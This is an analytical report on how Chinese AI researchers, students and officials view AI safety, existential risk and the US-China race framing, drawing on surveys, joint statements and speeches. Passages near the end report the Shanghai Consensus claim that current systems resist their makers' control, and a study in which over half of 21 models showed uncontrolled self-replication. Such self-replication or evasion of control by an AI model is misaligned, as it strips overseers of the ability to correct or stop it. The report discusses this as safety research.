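# What Chinese AI researchers say about safety, openness and an AI race

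## Who speaks for China's AI community, and what "race" can mean

China's AI community consists of the people who build AI at Chinese companies, state-backed laboratories and universities, and the advisers and commentators who speak publicly about that work. Chinese developers are the main foreign competitors of the leading American laboratories, and they release many of their models for anyone to download. American politicians and executives often describe the two countries as racing towards ever more powerful AI, and cite that race in arguments about regulation, chip exports and defence spending. It is hard to establish whether people in China see it the same way, because the speakers hold very different positions, several key words translate badly, and "race" has more than one meaning.

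### The speakers

Companies build most of the Chinese models that foreigners know. DeepSeek, in Hangzhou, grew out of a hedge fund. Alibaba, the e-commerce group, develops the Qwen models. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, and Tencent, which owns the messaging service WeChat, build models largely for their own apps. Moonshot, the maker of Kimi, and Zhipu, which uses the name Z.ai abroad, are younger firms with little business outside AI. Executives at all six speak for their companies, not the government, though they depend on its permission. Alex Colville of the China Media Project, a group that studies Chinese media and official language, noted in 2025 that a developer must file a model with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, and meet its standards before legally launching it.

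Some Americans draw no such line between firm and state. In a letter to the White House science office, OpenAI (2025) called DeepSeek both state-subsidised and state-controlled. The specifics it gave with that charge concerned Chinese laws that require DeepSeek to hand over user data on demand. Those laws apply to every company in China. They show that the state can demand user data from DeepSeek, but not that it tells the company's founder what to say about AI.

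State-backed laboratories, such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI), depend largely on public money, but their scientists still argue their own scientific positions. According to Transformer's 2026 article *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, BIGAI's director Zhu Songchun doubts that ever larger language models will lead to human-level AI. He thinks a system must be able to act in the physical world, as does Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. Other professors sit on government expert committees. These advisers may be passing on what officials think or trying to persuade them, and outsiders often cannot tell which. Commentators at think tanks and consultancies, such as Concordia AI in Beijing, which works on AI safety, have the least formal standing.

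Official positions come from the State Council (the cabinet), the ministries and regulators, and the Party's newspapers. The National Development and Reform Commission, the top economic planning body, compared AI in the *People's Daily* to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. That comparison was a government position, unlike Zhu's doubts about language models.

### Words that shift in translation

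Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means a system that matches people at most intellectual work, but definitions vary even in English. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) requires AGI to perform most cognitive tasks as well as the most competent humans, and reserves "superintelligence" for systems far beyond that. The Chinese term, 通用人工智能, translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", and Transformer's article treats it as less loaded than the English one. A Chinese executive who promises AGI may therefore mean a tool that works across many industries. The wording alone is weak evidence of this, though, because the English "general" is just as plain a word.

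Existential risk is the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. Loss of control, a narrower idea within it, means that people can no longer correct, limit or shut down a system. A person can worry a great deal about AI-related fraud, unemployment or censorship without worrying about either.

A developer releases a model with open weights when it lets anyone download the model's parameters, the numbers learned in training. Users can then run and modify the model on their own machines, and the developer cannot take it back. Many firms that do this keep the training data and code to themselves, so "open" here means less than for ordinary open-source software.

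The hardest word to translate is *anquan* (安全), which covers both safety, as in preventing accidents, and security, as in guarding against enemies. Officials also apply it to political order and information. In December 2024 seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, signed a pledge on AI *anquan*, translated in the English version as "AI safety and security". Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, saw the pledge as a sign that developers in China and the United States agree on the need for safeguards against catastrophe.

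Colville is more doubtful. He points to the standards that the Cyberspace Administration issued in March 2025, with input from ten of the seventeen signatories. Developers must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, refresh it at least once a month and guard against 31 risks. Violations of "core socialist values", such as undermining national unity, head the list. The China Media Project also asked three Chinese chatbots to recommend Uyghur cultural exchange programmes. The models from Zhipu and DeepSeek named none and produced stock praise of government policy, while Alibaba's named some but added similar praise. This is good evidence that the regulator puts political control first, but weak evidence about engineers' private views, since an engineer at Zhipu may fear losing control of AI and still have to pass the political tests. One has to see which dangers a Chinese speaker lists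 before counting a remark about *anquan* as a worry about catastrophe.

### Three senses of "race"

A columnist at the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, finds "race" an unsatisfactory metaphor because it suggests a finish line, a winner and a loser. Not everyone who uses the word believes in those things. It helps to distinguish three beliefs, each of which can be illustrated with an invented sentence.

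Commercial competition is rivalry among companies for users, staff and revenue. A company that plans to ship in June, for example, may worry that its customers will already have switched to a rival that shipped in May. That rival may well be another Chinese firm.

Catching up means trying to close a technical gap with the leading American laboratories, as in "Their best model is eight months ahead of ours, and with more chips we could halve that." This speaker dislikes being behind but expects to carry on even if the gap remains.

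An existential race is a contest in which losing means permanent subordination or catastrophe. On this view, whoever reaches AGI first will rule everyone else for good, so there is no time for another round of tests. The argument usually relies on recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system as good as a human researcher helps build a better successor, which then builds a better one still, perhaps very fast. A lead of a few months could then grow into one that no rival can close. Someone who doubts any step in this argument has much less reason to put speed ahead of every other aim.

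A remark like "we must not fall behind" fits all three meanings of "race". Which one applies depends on what the speaker thinks happens to whoever comes second, and what the speaker would sacrifice for speed. The plan that China's State Council published in 2017 set a goal of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030, which fits catching up. Reading it as an existential race requires the further belief that leadership, once gained, cannot be lost. OpenAI's letter to the White House recast the target, describing a Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030".

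Accounts of the race also differ on who is competing. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) sees two real, barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and the other between two superpowers. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a scholar of AI governance, accepts only the first. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes him as writing that the race to AGI that exists in practice is mostly among companies with headquarters in the United States.

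### How Americans came to describe a race

Race framing describes AI development as a contest between nations that one side must win. Transformer's article dates the American version to 2017, when the State Council's plan alarmed defence and technology circles. That year, according to a *New Yorker* report that the article cites, Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded this was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that restrictions on uses such as facial recognition would cause American firms to fall behind Chinese ones.

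The existential version took hold in Washington after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. Influential people came to believe that AGI was close, that it would arrive suddenly and that whoever had it first would gain lasting dominance. The Biden administration had already restricted China's access to advanced chips in October of that year, and slowing China down became the centre of its policy.

Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm a16z invests in AI companies, published a purer statement of the case on the firm's website. Fortune (2023) reported on the essay that June and quoted its ending: "We win, they lose." Andreessen goes through five risks commonly attributed to AI and dismisses four of them, including the idea that AI will kill us. He accepts that criminals and hostile governments will misuse AI, but thinks existing laws and defensive uses of AI can cope. The greatest risk,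 he then argues, is that China achieves global AI dominance and the West does not. He proposes driving AI into the economy as fast and as hard as possible, on the model of Ronald Reagan's Cold War strategy. Because he has already dismissed loss of control, he has little left to weigh against speed.

In November 2024 a public body, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, went further. The first of the 32 recommendations in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) is a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The commissioners define AGI as a system that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. They asked for multi-year contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies and for a top defence-priority rating for the supplies these companies need. All twelve commissioners voted for the report. Transformer's article describes one of them,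 Jacob Helberg, as an adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, which sells AI to the military.

Alexandr Wang ran Scale AI, a supplier of training data, when he bought a full-page advertisement in the *Washington Post* for 21 January 2025, the day after Donald Trump's inauguration. It read: "Dear President Trump, America must win the AI war." Albergotti (2025), in *Scale AI CEO to Trump*, reported Wang's explanation that the new White House planned to support the technology and was seeking the industry's advice. In an accompanying letter on Scale AI's website, Wang asks the government to change how it divides its AI spending, set up a task force on the workforce, make federal data usable by AI, increase energy supply, and regulate lightly while testing frontier models. He writes that leading companies spend about 60% of their AI investment on computing power, 30% on data and 10% on algorithms,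 while the government puts roughly 90% into algorithms. To correct that, Washington would have to spend more on data, which is Scale's business. The letter never mentions AGI. Wang's stated fear is of "falling and staying behind", which is somewhere between a race to catch up and one with a more permanent outcome.

OpenAI's letter, which its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, signed on 13 March 2025, uses the contest with China to support a longer list of requests. He asks for relief from state AI laws, arguing that China gains when American firms face burdens that Chinese firms don't. He also asks for freedom to train on copyrighted material, on the grounds that Chinese developers will probably use the same data. He makes similar arguments about export controls, infrastructure and government purchasing. According to Transformer's article, the letter mentions China more than 30 times.

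President Trump's officials still use the word "race" but have partly changed its meaning. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction. For David Sacks, then Trump's AI czar, winning meant that the world runs on American rather than Chinese technology, which sounds more like competing for market share than racing to build superintelligence. Trump has been less specific. Rendall and colleagues quote him from September 2026: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

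### Western objections

Many people in the West reject the race framing, so a comparison between "American" and "Chinese" attitudes is questionable from the start. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) cited a 2018 warning by Stephen Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh that race rhetoric could itself do harm. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum deny that a race to AGI has begun and oppose starting one. Their later paper with Rendall gives three reasons: at most one side can win, and it may not be the United States; fear of being overtaken could cause a war; and hurried developers could lose control of the result, in which case both countries would lose. The AI Now Institute, an American research group, calls the arms-race story a critical asset for US AI firms. The Bennett School of Public Policy's *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026) collects more essays against the zero-sum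 view. Even Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who argued in 2024 that democracies should build powerful AI first, was asking the industry to pace itself by September 2026.

These critics are less independent of one another than they may appear. Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote the 2018 warning and the research behind Transformer's article, and Rendall and colleagues rely on him for their account of the race narrative. The critics also disagree about causes. Transformer's article stresses companies seeking contracts and light regulation, whereas *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative* finds that officials and policy pundits drive the framing because they see AI's military uses as a national security matter. Transformer has a financial tie of its own, disclosing that its main funder, formerly Open Philanthropy, also paid for two of the think tanks that shaped Biden's policy on Chinese chips.

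### What a stated attitude can show

Public statements are weaker evidence about China than about the United States. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) explains in a footnote that policy deliberation in Beijing is opaque, so scholars infer intentions from public messaging and successive revisions of rules, whereas in Washington they could read hearings and public comments. Rendall and colleagues accordingly qualify their claim that China is not obviously trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, adding "at any rate in public".

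Because of limits on speech, a Chinese executive who thought government policy reckless would have strong reasons to keep quiet. So would one who wanted to beat America to superintelligence, if officials preferred to present the country as a cooperative partner. Silence about a race is therefore weak evidence that nobody wants one. Company leaders also speak with investors, recruits and regulators in mind, and grand talk of AGI may please investors and recruits more than regulators.

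Foreigners hear from Chinese researchers who attend international conferences, speak English and are willing to talk. The Chinese government has narrowed even that group. Reuters reported that it told AI leaders to avoid travel to the United States. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an interview study, shows how thin the evidence can be. A professor from China told the interviewer that users of the social network Weibo do not believe in an intelligence explosion and that Chinese AI companies are "very application oriented". The study calls its international comparisons speculative, and the professor was describing other people's views. The remark is also partly about timing, since the professor added that people think such an event is years away, and someone who thinks AGI is distant may still want to be first.

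A statement deserves more weight if the speaker had something to lose by making it, said the same thing to a Chinese audience, or did not expect it to be published. It deserves the most weight if the company's behaviour fits it, though even then it can be open to more than one interpretation. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. Transformer's article compares this ambition with the money available, noting that Zhipu has raised around $2 billion, including from its stock-market listing, while Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI. The gap could mean that the ambition is mostly talk, or equally that it is real but capital and chips are scarce.

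## Surveys of Chinese students and the public

Anonymous surveys avoid some of the problems with public statements, since students answering them do not have to please investors or get a model approved by a regulator. But most respondents to the Chinese surveys do not build AI, and small changes in wording greatly affect the results.

### Two Beijing universities in April 2024

Nick Corvino and Boshen Li surveyed 510 students at Tsinghua University and 518 at Peking University, the two most prestigious in China, for *Survey: How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI?* (2024). They recruited through each university's "Treehole" (树洞), an online forum that only current students can enter, and paid each respondent between 3 and 20 yuan ($0.42 to $2.80) through WeChat. They asked respondents to name their university, checked IP addresses and excluded anyone from elsewhere. About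 60% of the sample were men. Neither university publishes its gender ratio, but this was close to Corvino and Li's prior estimate, so they left the results unweighted. The students chose whether to take part, and those interested in AI were probably more likely to do so.

Among the students, 80% agreed that AI "will do more good than harm for society", and 7.5% disagreed. The Chinese government should regulate AI according to 85.3%, while 6% thought it should not. (The published report's opening summary misprints the 85.3% figure as 31%.) A worldwide six-month pause on large-scale AI systems had less support, with 35% in favour and 43% against. Half expected AI to become more intelligent than humans one day, and a third did not.

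Corvino and Li then asked the students to rank possible causes of human extinction. Misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend, came last, behind nuclear war, natural disaster, climate change and pandemics. On a separate question, 17% agreed that AI could threaten the human race and 64% disagreed. But existential risk placed fairly high when the students ranked the risks of AI itself. Surveillance and loss of privacy came top, with 26.6% of first choices, and existential risk received the second most. When Corvino and Li combined the full rankings, existential risk came third, behind misinformation.

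One person could give all of these answers without contradiction. A student might think nuclear war is much more likely than rogue AI to kill everyone, and worry about facial recognition and faked videos. She would rank AI last as a cause of extinction and surveillance first among AI's risks, and she would want the government to limit what companies do with her data. She may also doubt that two rival powers can keep AI out of cyberattacks without an agreement. She can hold all of these views without believing that AI will cause extinction. Her ranking also doesn't mean she thinks the danger is tiny, because she could give AI a one-in-twenty chance of ending humanity and still put it last if she thought nuclear war and the other causes were more likely.

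The result on cooperation is harder to interpret. Of the students, 60.7% disagreed with the statement "AI will be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States", and 25.7% agreed. Corvino and Li take the disagreement as a belief that safety requires cooperation, but a student who expects AI to be unsafe whatever the two governments do would also disagree. If the Chinese version used *anquan* for "safely", as seems likely, some students may have been thinking of national security. In favour of Corvino and Li's reading, people tend to agree with survey statements whatever they say, which would have lowered the share who disagreed. The result probably does show that most of these students did not trust each country to manage AI on its own. It shows less about a race, since students who want cooperation on safety may still want China to finish first. This was the closest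 the questionnaire came to that subject, and Corvino and Li did not ask whether China was in a race or had to win it.

Corvino and Li admit that fear of the authorities may have shaped some answers. The questions on regulation and cooperation were the most political, and on both, most respondents took a position close to the government's. Respondents also had to provide a WeChat ID to get paid. However, students who only wanted to please the state are unlikely to have named surveillance as their main worry, although the question did not distinguish between surveillance by companies and by officials. The 85% support for regulation also lacks a baseline, and these students might say that the government should regulate almost anything.

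All of this describes opinion on 18–20 April 2024, less than a month before OpenAI released GPT-4o and the American and Chinese governments held their first talks on AI. DeepSeek became famous abroad only in January 2025.

### How the students compare with Americans

Corvino and Li adapted many of their questions from Western polls, most directly from a poll of American adults by the research organisation Rethink Priorities. They also drew on polls by YouGov and Monmouth University, and compared their results with those of polls by Ipsos and by Harris and MITRE.

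| Question | Students, April 2024 | Americans | Obstacle to comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-month pause | 35% for, 43% against | YouGov: 58–61% for; Rethink Priorities: 51% for | The Americans answered in 2023, when the proposal was new |
| More good than harm | 80% agree | Ipsos: 35% | Ipsos published in January 2022, before ChatGPT |
| Worry in daily life | 49% largely unworried | Rethink Priorities: 72% | Same wording, but a year apart |
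| Government regulation | 85% for | Harris-MITRE: 82%; Rethink Priorities: 70%; Monmouth: 55% | Monmouth asked about a federal agency like the drug regulator |
| AI to surpass human intelligence | 50% agree | Rethink Priorities: 67% | Americans rated how likely it was |
| AI as a threat to humanity | 17% agree | YouGov: 44% | Americans rated extinction "very" or "somewhat" likely |

Corvino and Li conclude that Chinese students are less worried about AI than people in the United States and Europe. Their figures on a pause and on extinction support this, but the one question they copied word for word does not, because a smaller share of the Chinese students than of the American adults were unworried about AI's effects on their daily lives. AI's low ranking among causes of extinction doesn't show a difference between the countries, since Americans also ranked AI last when Rethink Priorities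 gave them a similar list.

The bigger problem is that the table compares elite students with ordinary adults, two groups that can differ widely even within one country. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed in July 2023 that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. When the Harvard Undergraduate Association put the same sentence to 273 Harvard undergraduates in 2024, about 40% agreed. That gap of about 30 points is similar to the gaps between Corvino and Li's students and YouGov's adults, which are 27 points on extinction and at most 26 on a pause. Elite students in both China and the United States may simply be less alarmed than other people. The Harvard poll had a small sample and came a year after the voter poll, so it can't establish how much of the difference is due to nationality,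 but it makes a purely national explanation look weak.

The Ipsos figures are better evidence of a national difference, because Ipsos asked people in both countries the same questions. In China, 78% of respondents saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI, the highest share in any country polled, compared with 35% of Americans. But in 2022 most people did not think of AI as including chatbots that could write essays, and enthusiasm for AI products is weak evidence of how someone would weigh the risk of a catastrophe.

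### The 2023 pause letter

In late March 2023, a year before the student survey, the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. *Voices from China on "Pause Giant AI Experiments"* (Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence, 2023) reported 566 replies from Chinese respondents to an online questionnaire about the letter, collected by 4 April. Its first author was Zeng Yi, who runs the centre, in Beijing, and has signed international warnings about AI.

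Of the respondents, 27.4% supported the pause the letter proposed, and a further 5.65% wanted to pause research on all large models. Another 30.6% opposed a pause, and 29.5% thought it would not work. The centre also asked whether every large model used in "social services" should have to follow an ethics, safety and governance framework, and 90.81% said yes, including 83% of those who had opposed the pause.

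In the same week, 27.4% of respondents supported a pause and 90.81% of the same group supported the framework. Quoted alone, the first figure could be used to show that the Chinese are relaxed about AI, and the second to show the opposite. The pause would have required more, since it had a start, a length and a technical threshold, and particular companies would have had to stop work. The framework had no stated contents and applied to models in use, so a researcher could support it and still begin a new training run. The 90.81% is therefore good evidence that few respondents objected to regulation in principle, but not of what they would give up for safety.

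The two surveys also asked about a pause differently, so the similarity between the centre's 27.4% (33% with the wider pause included) and Corvino and Li's 35% doesn't show that support held steady for a year. Nearly a third of the centre's respondents chose the answer that a pause would be ineffective, an option Corvino and Li didn't offer. Corvino and Li also specified that the pause would be worldwide, which removes the worry that only one side would stop.

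The written comments are more directly relevant to the question of a race. Those who opposed the pause or doubted it would work thought that the benefits outweighed the harms, that development and governance should go together, that nobody could enforce a halt, or that large models were overrated. The centre does not list fear of American companies getting ahead among these reasons. Its absence is less significant than it might seem, because the companies best placed to train something stronger than GPT-4 in April 2023 were American, and a pause would have done China little harm. The only comment on rivalry that the centre reports came from supporters of the pause, and described large models as dangerous as a tool of competition between nations. The centre attributes it to 0.15% of participants, which is less than one person in a sample of 566, so it was presumably a single remark.

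These respondents were not representative of the Chinese public either. The centre does not explain how it recruited them, and 92% knew what "giant AI models" were before taking the survey.

### Surveys of people who work on AI

The views of students and the public are not a reliable guide to those of staff at DeepSeek or Alibaba, partly because a pause that a student can support without giving anything up may shut down an engineer's own project. Familiarity with AI also changes opinions, and in more than one direction. Tsinghua students reported knowing more about AI than Peking University students did, and were less likely to believe that it would surpass human intelligence.

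The pause survey gives a rough idea of the difference, because the Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence reported the answers of people working on large models separately. Of this group, 45.7% opposed the pause, compared with 30.6% of all respondents, and 81.4% supported the mandatory framework, compared with 90.8%. Among other AI researchers, 93.2% supported the framework. If the same pattern holds elsewhere, polls of the public overstate how much restraint Chinese model builders would accept. But the group working on large models may have been very small. Both of its percentages match whole numbers of people out of 70 (32 and 57), although a multiple of 70 would fit equally well. Even a random sample of 70 would have a margin of error of about 12 points, and these respondents were self-selected and answered three and a half years ago.

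Larger international surveys of researchers have more respondents but do not isolate people working in China. The best known is the series run by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. In the first round, in 2016, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues asked 352 authors from two leading machine-learning conferences when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers (*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, 2017). The median answer was 28 years among those from China and 76 among those from the United States. "From China" meant that the respondent had taken a first degree there, so the group could include a Tsinghua graduate working for Google in California. Many of the Asian respondents had since moved abroad.

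*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, with results by continent, again according to first degree. Those educated in Asia expected machines to reach that level 11 years sooner than everyone else. They also gave a median 10% chance of AI causing human extinction, twice the figure for those educated in North America and Europe. This can be consistent with the student survey, despite appearing to reverse it, because a person who puts the risk at 10% could still disagree that AI threatens humanity and rank nuclear war above it. The doubling is also weak evidence of a real difference, since people tend to answer such questions in round numbers, and 10% is the next one up from 5%. When asked how advanced AI would turn out overall, the Asian-educated and North American-educated groups both gave an "extremely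 bad" outcome a 5% chance, but the Asian-educated group gave an "extremely good" outcome 15%, compared with 10%.

The difference over timing is more consistent. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues reported in the 2025 journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that it appeared in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Expecting human-level AI soon is part of the belief in an existential race, but the results don't show whether researchers inside China share that expectation, because "Asia" also includes India, Japan, South Korea and the rest of the continent. In its *FAQ* on the survey's methods, AI Impacts mentions a fourth round in 2024 and promises the results soon.

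O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, came closer by asking where people work. They analysed 4,260 responses collected in June and July 2024. Of the 3,765 respondents who named a country, about 300 (8%) worked in China. That would be enough for a useful estimate, but the paper gives no separate results for them. They would also not be typical of researchers in China, because the questionnaire was available only in English and went to people who had published papers in English. More than three-quarters of the whole sample worked in universities or research organisations, so it included relatively few company engineers from any country.

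O'Donovan and colleagues asked researchers to name their single greatest worry about AI. About 3% named existential risk and 11% named malicious use. Only 0.2%, or seven or eight people in the whole world sample, named competition or conflict between countries. Because the question recorded only each person's greatest worry, the answers don't show how many researchers thought a race was under way, either in the whole sample or among the 300 in China.

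## Senior scientists' warnings and joint statements since 2023

Surveys have not yet isolated the views of AI researchers working in China, but some of the country's most senior scientists have warned of catastrophe under their own names. In June 2025 Thomas Mahnken of the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, an American defence think tank, told Congress he suspected there was "no parallel conversation" in China about the risks of AI. Logogram's newsletter essay *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* cites his testimony as an example of what people who don't read Chinese tend to assume. But one of the scientists it discusses had published on machines surpassing humans ten years before he testified.

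### The statement before the Bletchley summit

In late October 2023, days before the British government's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, several Chinese academics who planned to attend, including the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao, signed a statement with Western colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian winner of the same award. The signatories warned that advanced AI would pose an "existential risk to humanity" in the coming decades.

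The signatories proposed creating an international regulatory body and requiring developers to register advanced systems and submit them to audits. A regulator would learn from registration which systems exist, and audits would help it judge what they can do. Developers would also have to provide instant shutdown procedures and spend 30% of their research budgets on safety. A laboratory with $100 million for research would have to spend $30 million on safety, while a rival outside the rule could spend its whole research budget on making its models more capable. This disadvantage is a good reason to want an international body, but it also makes the proposal hard to carry out.

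These demands were far more specific than the framework in the April 2023 pause survey, and they focused more on extinction than Western governments did. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued the same week, also dealt with algorithmic discrimination and effects on jobs, and the European Union's draft AI Act concentrated on rights such as privacy.

The statement's timeline of decades is compatible with Yao's view that human-level AI will have to act in the physical world. But signing a joint statement shows only that a scientist accepts its claims, not how he reached them or how likely he thinks they are.

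### Huang Tiejun, Zhou Bowen and Zhang Bo

Logogram's essay gives a fuller account of three other scientists, whom its author chose because they are among the most vocal on safety. Most of the speeches and articles it draws on are in Chinese, and many of the speeches were given only to Chinese audiences and not promoted abroad, so it is unlikely that the three were mainly trying to reassure foreigners. Logogram acknowledges that some Chinese experts may talk about safety to seem part of a global class of farsighted technologists.

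Huang Tiejun, a professor at Peking University, chairs the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a state-backed laboratory. In 2015 he wrote about a "superbrain", a machine that could match or surpass the human brain, and saw no fundamental barrier to building one. Such machines could run on faster hardware than neurons, work without rest, cooperate at any scale and improve themselves. Huang hoped they would be less "psychologically narrow-minded" than people and that humanity could merge into their evolution, though he admitted they might turn out to be devils rather than angels.

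A 2021 paper by Huang and six colleagues describes three sources of danger in AGI: people cannot interpret the model, its algorithms or hardware are unreliable, or its "consciousness" escapes control. Logogram finds the last idea muddled, because the paper uses "consciousness" to mean both a useful ability to learn and a tendency to evade people. The paper also recommends using evolutionary algorithms to give AGI human values, then calls this extremely difficult in the next paragraph.

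Huang has since distinguished sudden dangers from slow ones. An atomic explosion alarms everyone at once, whereas pollution from chemical fertiliser builds up before anyone can measure it properly. He counts the flood of poor AI-written text among the slow dangers. He expects AGI around 2045 and asks, when it arrives, "what will be left for us to do?"

Huang's proposed remedies have changed, or at least he has not reconciled them. He signed the 2023 pause letter, and in mid-2025 he claimed the letter was why GPT-5 had still not appeared. Logogram finds this implausible, since OpenAI had released other major models in the meantime. In the same interview, Huang said people should develop defences faster instead of slowing AI down. He has also called for as much investment in responding to risks as in development, though he doubts this will happen. His own academy has not been a major producer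 of safety research.

Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, says capability research has outrun safety research. In 2024 he proposed the "AI-45° Law", under which development should follow the diagonal of a graph with capability on one axis and safety on the other. A laboratory that makes its model much more capable without making it safer leaves the diagonal and should improve safety before continuing. The law is hard to apply because the two axes have no common unit, so a developer could choose a scale that always kept it on the diagonal.

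The laboratory has partly answered this by setting thresholds. In July 2025 it published a risk framework, written with Concordia AI, that sets warning levels and red lines for dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons, deception, self-replication and uncontrolled AI research by AI. An accompanying report describes tests of 18 models against these thresholds. Zhou also argues for building safety in from the start, or "making safe AI" rather than "making AI safe". Logogram doubts that his laboratory has done this yet. The laboratory's showcase model, SafeWork-R1, was fine-tuned on examples of reasoning and then trained with reinforcement learning, roughly as other developers train their reasoning models.

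Zhang Bo, who helped found Tsinghua University's AI research group in 1978, thinks current systems are already defective because those that learn from data are fragile and hard to explain or control. He said in 2022 that people had expected to lose control of robots only when they became as intelligent as humans, but "we have already lost control while machines' intelligence remains so rudimentary". Zhang was using "lost control" more broadly than people who fear extinction do, to include a neural network that makes baffling mistakes but can still be switched off by its owner.

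At that time Zhang dismissed the idea that people would misuse AI to make weapons, and worried more about fraud using faked videos. He wanted laws and public pressure to deal with deliberate misuse, and rigorous testing and supervision to prevent accidents. He also expects people to lose control of machines that surpass them, and warns of "catastrophic consequences" if AI develops "subjective consciousness". Logogram takes that phrase to mean something like long-term goals, awareness of its situation and the ability to plan. Zhang has a commercial reason to stress these problems, as he is chief scientist at RealAI, which sells AI security. But he was making similar points before ChatGPT made them popular.

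The sharpest disagreement is between Zhang and Zhou. Zhang holds that an intelligent machine needs some freedom and initiative and therefore cannot be completely obedient. Zhou's programme depends on engineers being able to raise safety and capability together, along the diagonal on his graph. If Zhang is right, this becomes harder as the machine becomes more capable. Chess programs offer some support for Zhou, since they find moves that their makers could not predict but are no harder to switch off. It is less clear that this holds for a system that can use other computers and understand that someone is about to switch it off.

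Huang welcomes machines that surpass humans more than the other two do. He gives AGI the mission of guarding human civilisation and expanding it into space, while Zhang wants to restrict any machine more intelligent than people. Logogram cites no probability of catastrophe from any of the three. The closest thing to a forecast is Huang's date for AGI, which predicts capability rather than catastrophe.

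### The Shanghai Consensus and a national safety body

In July 2025 Yao signed another joint warning, the Shanghai Consensus. It came out of the fourth meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series that scientists from China, the United States and Canada have led since 2023. Concordia AI's *Special Edition*, a newsletter on that month's events, gives a detailed account, but Concordia has a stake in the statement because its chief executive, Brian Tse, also signed it. Other signatories included Bengio; Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate; Xue Lan, who directs Tsinghua's institute for international AI governance; Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister; and Zhu Yibo, a co-founder of the Chinese AI company StepFun.

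The signatories called for safety assurances from developers, research on systems that are safe by design, and global red lines on how AI may behave. One such red line might forbid an AI system from copying itself to other computers without permission. The signatories wanted these limits to be verifiable so that countries would not have to rely on one another's promises.

They were also more worried about existing systems than participants in earlier dialogues, whose statements placed the danger mostly in the future. The Consensus claims that some current systems have both the ability and the propensity to undermine their makers' efforts to control them. Researchers at the Shanghai AI Laboratory soon published related evidence. They put 21 language models into situations where copying themselves might seem useful, such as a sudden surge in workload, and over half showed a tendency towards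 uncontrolled self-replication, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*. The researchers designed those situations to draw out the behaviour, so the result doesn't show how often it occurs in ordinary use.

The 2025 World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC) opened the day after the dialogue ended. Zheng Nanning, a former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University, gave a keynote on AI that can understand goals and make plans. One slide dealt with safety. Zheng argued that AI could already improve itself to some extent, and that once it ran its own training it would develop faster and could "exceed the boundaries of human forecasts and control".

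This is recursive self-improvement, which people who believe in an existential race cite as a reason to hurry. Zheng drew the opposite conclusion, warning that rapid deployment would probably weaken human oversight. In Concordia's paraphrase, he described the strategic advantages that companies or countries gain from it as temporary, which leaves little reason to race if the loss of control is permanent. Zheng had not spoken publicly about such risks before, but he had briefed the Politburo, the Communist Party's 24 most senior officials, on AI that April.

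Leading Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association in February 2025 at the French government's AI summit to represent China on AI safety, as Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) reported. The association presents itself as the counterpart of other countries' AI safety institutes. At WAIC that July, it ran the conference's first plenary session on safety and used the session to release an updated version of the Chinese companies' safety pledges. Huo Fupeng, an official from the National Development and Reform Commission, told the audience that the founding institutions had acted "with the support of the government", which no official had publicly confirmed before.

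Soon after China proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation, Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* predicted that the new organisation would replace the association as the country's main vehicle for safety governance. The association was still active a year later, when it held a closed-door dialogue on frontier AI and critical infrastructure on 18 July 2026, during the next WAIC, according to Tsinghua University's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026).

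### WAIC in July 2026

Concordia AI held its own safety forum at WAIC the next morning. Zhou, Xue Lan and Bengio spoke, and the subjects included recursive self-improvement and open weights, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*. 新浪科技's *多份AI安全治理成果在上海集中发布* (2026) reported that more than 20 experts took part and that one of the three themes was how to respond if AI agents escape control. An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks by itself, for instance by running programs or using websites.

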